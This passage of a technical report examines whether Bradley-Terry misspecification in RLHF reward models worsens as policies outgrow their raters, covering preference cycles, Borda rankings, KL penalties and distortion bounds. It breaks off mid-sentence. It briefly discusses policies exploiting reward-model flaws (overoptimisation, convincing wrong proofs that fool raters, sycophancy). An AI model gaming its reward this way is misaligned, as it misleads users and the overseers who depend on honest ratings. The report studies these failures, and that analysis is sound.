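# Whether Bradley-Terry misspecification will matter more as models outgrow their raters

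## How RLHF turns comparisons into a score, and three ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict those choices by giving each response a single numerical score, and further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

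People's real choices break the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, but training mostly works anyway for now. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is less clear that it will remain useful, because language models are getting better at finding high-scoring responses and some of their work is already hard for raters to assess. The mismatch between the formula and people's choices might then do more harm than it does now.

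### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. Its three stages are still standard, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the same sequence.

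Training starts with people writing good responses to a set of prompts, which the language model learns to imitate. This yields a first policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the baseline for measuring later changes.

To collect comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere. The rater picks the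 more informative first response, which adds one record to the dataset containing the prompt, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$.

The Bradley-Terry model ties such records to scores. It gives the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of $y$ as an answer to $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gaps carry information, since adding ten points to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were.

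The network that produces the scores is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This procedure uses maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices between two options.

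In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two policies part, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, take as the foundation for a whole family of later methods:

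$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. OpenAI added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The comparison and reinforcement stages can be repeated, with raters judging responses from the current best policy, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from policies trained only with supervised learning.

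### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, whichever response it is compared with. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe a model of raters that would make this true. In their model, every response has a fixed utility, which each rater perceives with a personal bias. The rater picks whichever response looks better. Across raters, the difference between a rater's biases toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution.

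The logistic curve is a separate assumption from the single score. If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve but ranks responses the same way. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the ranking right. That is true for picking the best of several responses, but under a KL penalty the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the gaps appear in the exponent of the optimal policy. Christiano and colleagues had already found that the plain curve gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 when the scores are far apart, since raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. To correct for this, they modeled a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

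Because the formula gives each response a single score, it makes preferences strongly transitive. If raters prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues also show by counting that the scores can't represent every possible set of preferences. Among $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own probability, but the scores have only $n-1$ free values. For an InstructGPT task with nine responses, that is 36 probabilities and 8 free values.

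A cycle shows what gets lost. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a population with three types of rater in equal numbers. Each type has a firm opinion on one pair and tosses a coin on the other two:

- one type always prefers B to A;
- another always prefers A to C;
- the remaining type always prefers C to B.

When these raters' choices are pooled, B beats A two times in three, A beats C two times in three, and C beats B two times in three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of a choice equal the score gap, and the gaps around any loop must add up to zero, since $(r_B - r_A) + (r_A - r_C) + (r_C - r_B) = 0$. Here each of the three log odds is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so they add up to about 2.1 and no set of scores can fit them. The cycle comes from pooling, since no single rater in this population has circular preferences.

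The remaining assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In the usual counterexample, which Fang and colleagues mention, a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. A blue bus then starts on the same route, identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the car and the red bus stay at even odds, so each of the three options gets a third. But a traveller who does not care about colour would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, making the car twice as likely as the red bus. This is a context effect, in which something other than the two options changes the preference between them. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at once, and the training loss treats every pair from such a ranking as if it had been compared alone.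 Even when raters see only two responses, the order of the responses can shift their choices, and so can a habit of weighing accuracy heavily in one pair and tone in another.

Raters can disagree without violating the Bradley-Terry model. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two raters would agree at about that rate if each chose the more popular response with probability 0.84, which is what the model predicts for a score gap of 1.6 points.

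### Three faults and a test

A reward model can give a bad response a high score for different reasons, which discussions of RLHF tend to list together. For instance, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a survey of RLHF's limitations that lists distribution shift and reward misgeneralisation alongside the difficulty of representing diverse values with a single reward. These problems need largely different remedies, so it helps to distinguish three faults.

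The model is misspecified when no score reproduces the raters' true choice probabilities, however much data there is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a suitable score exists if and only if every response can be assigned a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that, for each compared pair, the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The three-way cycle fails that condition.

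Rater error means raters consistently prefer the worse response. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such preferences perfectly, because its formula doesn't assume that the preferred response is better.

Estimation error is the gap between the reward model that training produced and the best one possible. Too few comparisons, comparisons of the wrong responses, or too small a network can each cause it.

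"Misspecification" is also used more broadly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" for any reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious component, and attributes the mixture to the finite data behind the estimate. In the narrow sense, that is estimation error, not misspecification. Raheja and Pochhi come closer to the division above when they name two approximations in RLHF: turning pairwise preferences into single scores, and generalising from finite data to new responses. Neither covers rater error, since the raters could be wrong even if both approximations were perfect.

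A thought experiment separates the three. Suppose the same raters supply unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of responses, to a network as large as necessary. If the fault disappears while the reward model still gives one score per response, it was estimation error. If it remains, the next step is to replace the reward model with a general preference model, which takes both responses as input and can output any probability for the pair. Munos and colleagues train models of this kind. A fault that disappears only at this step is misspecification, and one that survives both changes comes from the raters. The comparisons must cover every pair because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, even when a suitable score exists, fitting recovers the true probabilities only for pairs that raters actually see, so repeating the same few pairs would not be enough.

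No set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit the majority cycle, even with unlimited data, so the fault is misspecification. A general preference model can record that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each two times in three. That still leaves open what a policy should do about the cycle, and Munos and colleagues propose one that mixes the three responses.

If raters all add the same fixed bonus for length to their sense of quality, a single score can still fit their preferences. A general preference model would reproduce the same bonus, so if length has no value of its own, the fault is rater error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias alongside transitivity as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, but changing the model would not remove this bias. There are two exceptions. A reward model that favours length more than its raters do has learned a shortcut, which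 is estimation error. And raters who care about length in some pairings but not in others may have preferences that no single score can fit.

Suppose a policy writes a wrong proof that looks convincing. Raters who cannot follow the argument judge it by its fluency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. More comparisons from the same raters only reinforce this error in the reward model, and a general preference model learns the same error. This is rater error again, and probably the case most people have in mind when they worry about models outgrowing their raters.

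In the last case, the reward model gives a high score to a response unlike anything in its training data. Raters would immediately reject the response, but they were never shown anything like it. This is estimation error, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would score the response correctly given enough comparisons of the right sort. The choice of pairs can cause the same error on more ordinary responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach format and coarse refusals but not subtle truthfulness.

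The test misses some effects of how responses are presented, because a general preference model in the form that Munos and colleagues use assigns one probability to each pair, regardless of the order of the two responses or what else was on the screen. It would average over a rater's habit of favouring the response on the left, or over the influence of a third option. To capture those effects, the model needs the order and the other options as inputs.

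Rater bias and model misfit can also occur together and push scores in opposite directions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, two of which share a trait. The raters favour the trait on average, measured in log odds, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives lower scores to the responses that have it. The preferences contain a cycle in which response A beats B 98% of the time, B beats C 94% of the time, and C beats A 64% of the time.

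### What it means to outgrow a rater

A policy can outgrow its raters in several ways, and each bears on the three faults differently.

Training can optimise harder, with a smaller $\beta$ or a longer run, which moves the policy further from the same starting point. Optimisation strength is usually measured by the KL divergence between the two. The formula for the optimal policy shows why stronger optimisation magnifies mistakes of every kind. If a response's score is half a point too high, its odds against a correctly scored rival rise by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Early RLHF seems to have optimised only mildly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic's 2022 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters found that reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence,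 which suggested that most of the training remained in a small region around the initial policy. Experience from that period is therefore weak evidence about policies that move much further.

A more capable policy can also find higher-scoring responses at the same KL divergence. The optimal policy only reweights responses that have nonzero probability under the reference policy, and a stronger reference policy can produce proofs, programs and styles of persuasion that a weaker one never would. If some of these have scores that are too high, training can find them without a smaller $\beta$.

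As policies improve, raters increasingly choose between two good responses, and the gap in quality between them shrinks. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers that users saw side by side and remarks on how close they are. Small gaps slow learning because, in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, the margin between responses is one of two factors that determine how much data a fit needs. They also let small deviations change the result. If context shifts the log odds by 0.2 against the leading response, its chance of winning drops from 88% to 86% when it leads by two points, but from 52% to 48% when it leads by 0.1, so most raters then prefer the other response.

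Finally, raters may be unable to check the outputs. Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, that judging a response is far easier than generating one, but this may stop being true for a long proof or a large program. The direct consequence is rater error. Whether the model is also misspecified depends on how raters choose when they cannot tell which response is better. One score may describe their choices very well if they all fall back on the same cue, such as fluency, but may not if they use different cues for different pairs.

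### What it means to matter more

A rise in bad outcomes does not show that misspecification has become more important, because stronger policies could do worse on account of rater error or estimation error alone. The relevant quantity is the loss that a better preference model would have avoided. Let $s$ stand for the strength of the policy in any of the senses above. Let $\pi_{\text{BT}}(s)$ be the policy that results from the best possible Bradley-Terry score, and $\pi_{\text{gen}}(s)$ the policy that results from a general preference model, with the same raters and unlimited comparisons in both cases. With $V$ as a measure of how good a policy is, the loss is

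$$L(s) = V\big(\pi_{\text{gen}}(s)\big) - V\big(\pi_{\text{BT}}(s)\big),$$

and misspecification matters more if $L(s)$ grows with $s$. If raters start to accept wrong proofs, and both policies produce them equally often, then both lose quality and $L(s)$ stays where it was.

$V$ can measure either how often raters prefer one policy's responses to the other's or the responses' true quality, and the choice matters. The two measures should mostly agree when raters are reliable. But a general preference model reproduces unreliable raters' bad judgement more faithfully than the cruder Bradley-Terry score does, so it could do worse on true quality.

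$L(s)$ is difficult to measure with Munos and colleagues' method because the method changes two things at once. It replaces the score with a general preference model, and the goal of maximising the score with the goal of finding a policy that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues also show that maximising a Bradley-Terry score can conflict with what raters prefer even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from the new goal, and that part should not be counted as loss from misspecification.

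### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble can now take a definite form.

1. Raters' preferences deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, so that no score reproduces them.
2. The deviation is larger among the responses that stronger policies produce.
3. Policies gain from the deviation: training moves them towards responses whose scores are too high because of the misfit.
4. The preference data stays the kind it is now, with raters choosing between two responses and a reward model fitted to their choices.

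If all four hold, the loss from misspecification should grow as models outgrow their raters.

The easiest premise to accept is that preferences deviate from the Bradley-Terry model at all. Lambert states in his eighth lecture that essentially none of the conditions for a single utility function hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. But a deviation of constant size would give no reason to expect the problem to get worse. Lambert also says that preferences can become intransitive at high complexity, which is close to the second premise, but he offers this as a general observation, not a measurement.

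The third premise is that the misfit favours worse responses and that training can reach them. Both conditions are necessary for real damage. Preferences might form a cycle among responses that are all excellent, for example, and a policy that settled on any one of them would lose very little.

Lambert reports that almost everyone still reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response for the Bradley-Terry loss. Collecting new comparisons doesn't change this. In its 2022 study, Anthropic retrained its preference models about once a week on new feedback, so raters saw different responses but gave the same kind of judgement. Other practices do change the judgement. In mathematics, developers can build pairs automatically, without a rater, by placing a correct solution above an incorrect one. A language model can label the pairs instead of a person, which is called AI feedback. A person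 can also judge with the help of debate or AI-written critiques, two forms of scalable oversight. If such data replaces unaided human choice in the areas where policies are strongest, the fourth premise fails, and training no longer has the problem that the other three describe.

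## What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when raters do not follow the model

Fitting a reward model always yields a set of scores, even when no scores could match the raters' choices. In that case, the scores depend on how often raters saw each pair as well as on what they preferred.

### The nearest fit

For a given prompt, write $p(y \succ y')$ for the true chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $w(y,y')$ for the share of comparisons that put these two responses side by side. The weights $w$ make up the comparison distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising

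$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big).$$

Each KL term measures the mismatch between the true and fitted probabilities of one choice, and is zero when they agree. The result is a KL projection, meaning the closest approximation to the raters' preferences that a single score can express. If some score fits perfectly, every term is zero at the optimum and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted most accurately.

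Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 16 items. They began with preferences that a known score fits exactly, then altered them so that no score fits exactly but the known score is still the best approximation. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to that score in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only to 6.6 points for the altered ones. The 6.6-point error was still falling slowly, so some of it is estimation error, but most of the difference between the two cases is misfit that more data would not remove.

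The way developers build pairs can also decide whether a perfect score exists. Suppose winning responses come from one source, with probabilities $p_+(y \mid x)$, and losing responses from another, with probabilities $p_-(y \mid x)$, and the two are drawn independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

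A developer can arrange this by pairing the output of a "good" generator with that of a "bad" one. But such data record the developer's view of the generators, and nobody has judged the individual responses. When the winner is an edited version of the loser, the two are not independent and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

### A cycle whose winner depends on the pairs

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each response must equal the wins it actually gets, with every pair weighted by how often raters compare it:

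$$\sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,p(y\succ y').$$

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins 0.75 of its comparisons with one rival and 0.25 with the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict the same total, with 0.5 against each rival. The fit therefore gives all three responses the same score, and training on these scores would not change the policy.

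Now let raters compare A with B eight times as often as they compare either of them with C, so that the weights are 8:1:1. C still meets A and B equally often and still has a total of 1, which puts its score midway between theirs. With $d = r(A) - r(B)$, the condition for A becomes

$$8\,\sigma(d) + \sigma(d/2) = 8(0.75) + 0.25 = 6.25,$$

and the solution is $d \approx 0.87$. The fit ranks A first, C second and B last.

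| Choice | True rate | Fitted rate, equal weights | Fitted rate, weights 8:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| B over C | 75% | 50% | 39% |
| C over A | 75% | 50% | 39% |

The fit now has the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, but it is still the best available. The mismatch on the common pair drops from 0.131 to 0.005, which outweighs a doubling to 0.264 on each of the rare pairs. By symmetry, with the same rater preferences, a dataset heavy in B–C comparisons would put B first, and one heavy in C–A comparisons would put C first.

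Such weights can arise without anyone choosing them. If both responses in a pair are independent samples from a policy that writes A and B each eight times as often as C, then comparisons of A with B, A with C, and B with C occur in the ratio 8:1:1. A new policy can therefore change the fitted ranking even if the raters' preferences stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the possibility that contributors who understand the aggregation rule could deliberately shape the outcome through the comparisons they supply. In ordinary RLHF, this power lies mostly with the developer, who picks the pairs.

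### Borda scores and Condorcet winners

In voting theory, the Borda score of an option is the chance that it beats a randomly drawn rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results that connect Borda scores to RLHF. The main result is that the fitted scores rank responses exactly by Borda score if comparisons are unlimited, the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the reward model can give any response any score. The proof uses the balance condition above, whose right-hand side, averaged over random rivals, is the Borda score. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score requires a higher fitted score. In the 8:1:1 example, the Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, the same order as the fitted scores.

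A Borda ranking can place another response above the Condorcet winner, which is the response that a majority prefers to every other response. Suppose 55% of raters rank A above B above C, 40% rank B above C above A, and 5% rank C above B above A. A is the Condorcet winner because 55% of raters prefer it to each rival. But B beats C 95% of the time, so against a randomly chosen rival B wins 70% of the time and A only 55%. With equal comparison weights, the Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.44 points above A and so predicts that 61% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

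It is debatable whether that outcome is bad, because nobody ranks B last, while 45% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Some developers might want that trade-off for a general-purpose assistant. The result's dependence on the comparison distribution is harder to defend, because that distribution has nothing to do with what people want.

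The fitted scores can depend on something as arbitrary as the number of near-duplicate responses in the pool. In the 75% cycle, adding paraphrases of B gives A more chances to win and C more chances to lose, so A's score rises and C's falls even though raters' preferences have not changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the paraphrases would not change the other scores. Halpern and colleagues suggest that this effect could grow as models write more fluent paraphrases of the same answer. That would directly link stronger models to more harmful misspecification, but they report no measurement of it.

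Some failures that look similar come instead from restrictions on the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. In their example, every voter prefers one candidate to another, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second candidate higher. A reward model with unrestricted scores would not make this mistake, because a candidate that every voter ranks above another also has the higher Borda score. This report therefore counts the mistake as estimation error.

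### The transitive part and the cyclic part

It is possible to separate the part of raters' preferences that a score can express from the part that it cannot. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, work with the log odds of each choice, $M(y,y') = \log\big[p(y\succ y')/p(y'\succ y)\big]$, and split them as

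$$M(y,y') = \underbrace{s(y)-s(y')}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{c(y,y')}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

The score $s(y)$ is the average of $M(y,y')$ over all responses $y'$, counting zero for $y$ against itself. Subtracting $s(y) - s(y')$ from $M(y,y')$ leaves the cyclic part, which sums to zero over the other responses for each $y$. The split is unique. For nine responses, the cyclic part accounts for 28 of the 36 free values. In the 75% cycle, every log odds around the loop is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and the averages are all zero, so the preferences are entirely cyclic.

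Okahara and colleagues explain that a fit keeps the transitive part of the preferences and discards the rest when the data are numerical margins from a complete and balanced set of comparisons. They say this fails for plain wins and losses because the Bradley-Terry fit matches probabilities, which are a nonlinear (logistic) function of the log odds.

If A gains two points of quality in the 75% cycle, the transitive part places it two points above both B and C, which are level. Raters then prefer A to B 96% of the time, A to C 71% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, as before. With equal comparison weights, the fit puts A only 1.43 points above B and puts B 0.40 points above C, so the cyclic part has distorted the scores. Quality alone would give A an 88% win rate against either rival. The cyclic part raises A's log odds against B and lowers them by the same amount against C. The increase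 lifts A's win rate against B only to 96%, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there, while the decrease lowers its win rate against C to 71%.

Okahara and colleagues apply their method to dominance contests among animals, so their data cannot show how large the cyclic part is in comparisons of language-model responses. The same split does appear in some trained preference models for language.

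### Why present training tolerates the mismatch

Given these results, it needs explaining that RLHF works as well as it does. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, look for the answer in how developers collect labels. They assume that for any two distinct responses to a prompt, exactly one rater compares them. Different raters may handle different pairs, and even one rater's answers may form a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that the fit puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and that it reproduces the full majority ranking if the majorities form one. Every pair has the same weight and every recorded preference is all or nothing, so a response's Borda score is just its number of wins, and a response that beats all the others has the most. (Strictly speaking, its best-fitting score is infinite, since raising it always improves the fit, so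 the result concerns the order of the scores.)

The assumption is realistic within a single InstructGPT task, where one rater ranked all the responses and so labelled each pair once. It does not extend to the many other responses the policy could have written. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, the result holds trivially and explains little.

A bigger difficulty is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. The theorem applies to the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the population's winner. In the 55/40/5 population, suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each pair. A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time, so B is the recorded Condorcet winner more often than A. If one rater labels all three pairs, A comes first 55% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, with different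 raters on each. Its scores will probably reflect the average of those labels, which approximates the population's choice probabilities and so leads back to the Borda ranking.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of hiring more than one rater per comparison. They propose that developers who can afford several raters take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and puts the population's Condorcet winner first. Their proof requires equal weights on all pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent RLHF projects already reduce labels to majority votes. The vote discards how close each contest was, so a 55% majority counts the same as a 95% one. It also leaves a true cycle unresolved, because each response in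 the 75% cycle still wins one contest and loses one.

A more intuitive reason for tolerance is that most pairs in RLHF data may differ so much in quality that a small cyclic part cannot change which response ranks higher. In the example with two extra points for A, the quality gap is larger than the cyclic push of 1.1, so majorities no longer form a cycle and the equally weighted fit puts A first. There is little evidence that real data look like this. Measuring it directly would require labels from many raters on each pair, which datasets with one label per comparison do not provide. Pukdee and colleagues found that widening the gaps between items while keeping their order made the learned ranking more accurate, especially for the closest pairs. But the preferences in that test followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the gain came from lower estimation error.

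The fit can misorder even a pair with a large gap if raters seldom compare the two directly. With the preferences from the last example, it puts B above A when raters compare A and B less than about once for every 24 times they compare each of them with C, even though they choose A over B 96% of the time. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on their results against C, and raters choose B over C 75% of the time but A over C only 71% of the time.

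The KL penalty gives a better-founded reason. Suppose raters compare pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a response from that policy. Halpern and colleagues show that training with the penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score. The new policy therefore beats the reference policy at least half the time, however cyclic the preferences are.

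In the 8:1:1 example, the reference policy produces A and B 47% of the time each and C 6% of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ changes these shares to 67% for A, 28% for B and 5% for C. Raters prefer the trained policy's responses to the reference policy's 54% of the time, although the scores rank two of the three pairs in the wrong order. These errors have little effect because both involve C, which both policies rarely produce.

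This protection covers only comparisons between the new policy and the reference policy it started from, so a policy that always writes A would beat the reference policy 60% of the time and still lose to C 75% of the time. The protection also holds only if the pairs come from the reference policy.

### Worst cases

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how badly RLHF can do when each user follows a Bradley-Terry model but users want different things. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(y)-u(y')]\big)$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how reliably users choose the response they like better. If a user shown responses with utilities 0 and 1 picks the worse one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6. The combined choices of users with different utilities generally do not follow a Bradley-Terry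 model, so a model that gives each response a single score is misspecified for the population. Users judge by their own utilities, so rater error plays no part in this misspecification.

Their measure of failure is distortion, the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. Some distortion is unavoidable. A few users who care intensely about one response can be balanced by many who slightly prefer the others, so that every pair splits evenly. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can then tell which response has the highest average utility. The resulting lower bound, which applies to every method, is

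$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

or about 2.34 when $\kappa$ is 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues that works from a general preference model, never does worse than this bound. RLHF does so in a way that depends on how developers choose the pairs and on how far the policy may move. Gölz and colleagues impose a hard limit on the KL divergence, and they show that every limit corresponds to some strength of the usual penalty.

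| Conditions | RLHF, worst case | Nash learning, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, responses drawn independently | At most $D(\kappa)^2$, about 5.5 for $\kappa = 4.6$ | $D(\kappa)$, about 2.34 |
| KL limit, responses drawn independently | At least exponential in $\kappa$ | $D(\kappa)$ |
| KL limit, pairs drawn jointly | Unbounded for any $\kappa$ | $D(\kappa)$ |

The construction behind the exponential bound shows why a KL limit makes things worse. An example with $\kappa = 4.6$ has three responses: a popular one, a modest one and a niche one. For 95% of users, these responses have utilities of 1, 0.22 and 0, respectively. The other 5% value only the niche response, at 1. Averaged over all users, the utilities are 0.95 for the popular response, 0.21 for the modest one and 0.05 for the niche one.

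Raters see the popular response 99 times as often as either of the others. The niche response beats it 5.9% of the time, because a few raters love it, and the modest response beats it 5.1% of the time. Raters who compare the niche and modest responses directly prefer the modest one 70% of the time, but these comparisons are so rare that they hardly affect the fit, which scores the niche response about 0.08 points higher.

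Without a KL limit this would be harmless, because RLHF would converge on the popular response. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes the popular response and splits its output between the other two. A KL limit of $\log 2$ lets the policy concentrate on either of those two but not on the popular one. RLHF then selects the niche response, which gives users about a quarter of the average utility of the modest one. As $\kappa$ grows, a smaller minority can distort the fit, so the ratio of the modest response's average utility to the niche one's grows exponentially.

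Under the usual penalty, the 0.08-point lead raises the odds of the niche response over the modest one by 8% when $\beta$ is 1, but multiplies them by about 2,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

Distortion can be unbounded only when the two members of a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues give the practical example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes between two anonymous language models. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its ranking may be sensitive to which models it pairs. They prove that severe distortion is possible under some sampling patterns, but they do not show that it has occurred on Chatbot Arena.

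These bounds come close to a theoretical version of the loss $L(s)$, since they compare a score with a general preference model on the same population, although the two methods also have different goals. We can infer little from the bounds about typical losses. The exponential bound relies on a comparison distribution very unlike the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two are the same. InstructGPT was probably closer to the second case, because most of its comparisons came from supervised policies like the one that reinforcement learning started from. The mismatch grows if a developer trains a stronger model on comparisons of an older model's responses. The new reference policy may then concentrate on responses that raters have rarely compared with one another, and a KL penalty would keep the policy close to those responses.

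## Whether stronger optimisation makes preference cycles costlier

Cycles are the best-known way for preferences to depart from the Bradley-Terry model. The argument that stronger optimisation will make them more harmful has three steps: first, raters' preferences contain cycles; second, cycles are more common among good responses that resemble one another, which stronger policies write more often; and third, optimising harder lets a policy gain from the cycles in a way that leaves raters worse off. There is evidence for each step, though often for a weaker version than the argument needs.

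### Cycles in one person's choices

The classic evidence for preference cycles is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky repeatedly offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the prize fell from $5 to $4 and the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24, both in equal steps. Some participants usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, apparently ignoring the small difference in odds. When choosing between gambles from opposite ends of the set, they noticed the difference and took the better odds, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky explained this with a lexicographic semiorder, a rule by which people decide on the most important attribute unless the difference is too small to matter, and then turn to the next.

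People don't always choose the same way twice, so Tversky tested a condition on probabilities, weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, object that a person can fail this test without ever having circular preferences, by switching between ordinary rankings from one trial to the next. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

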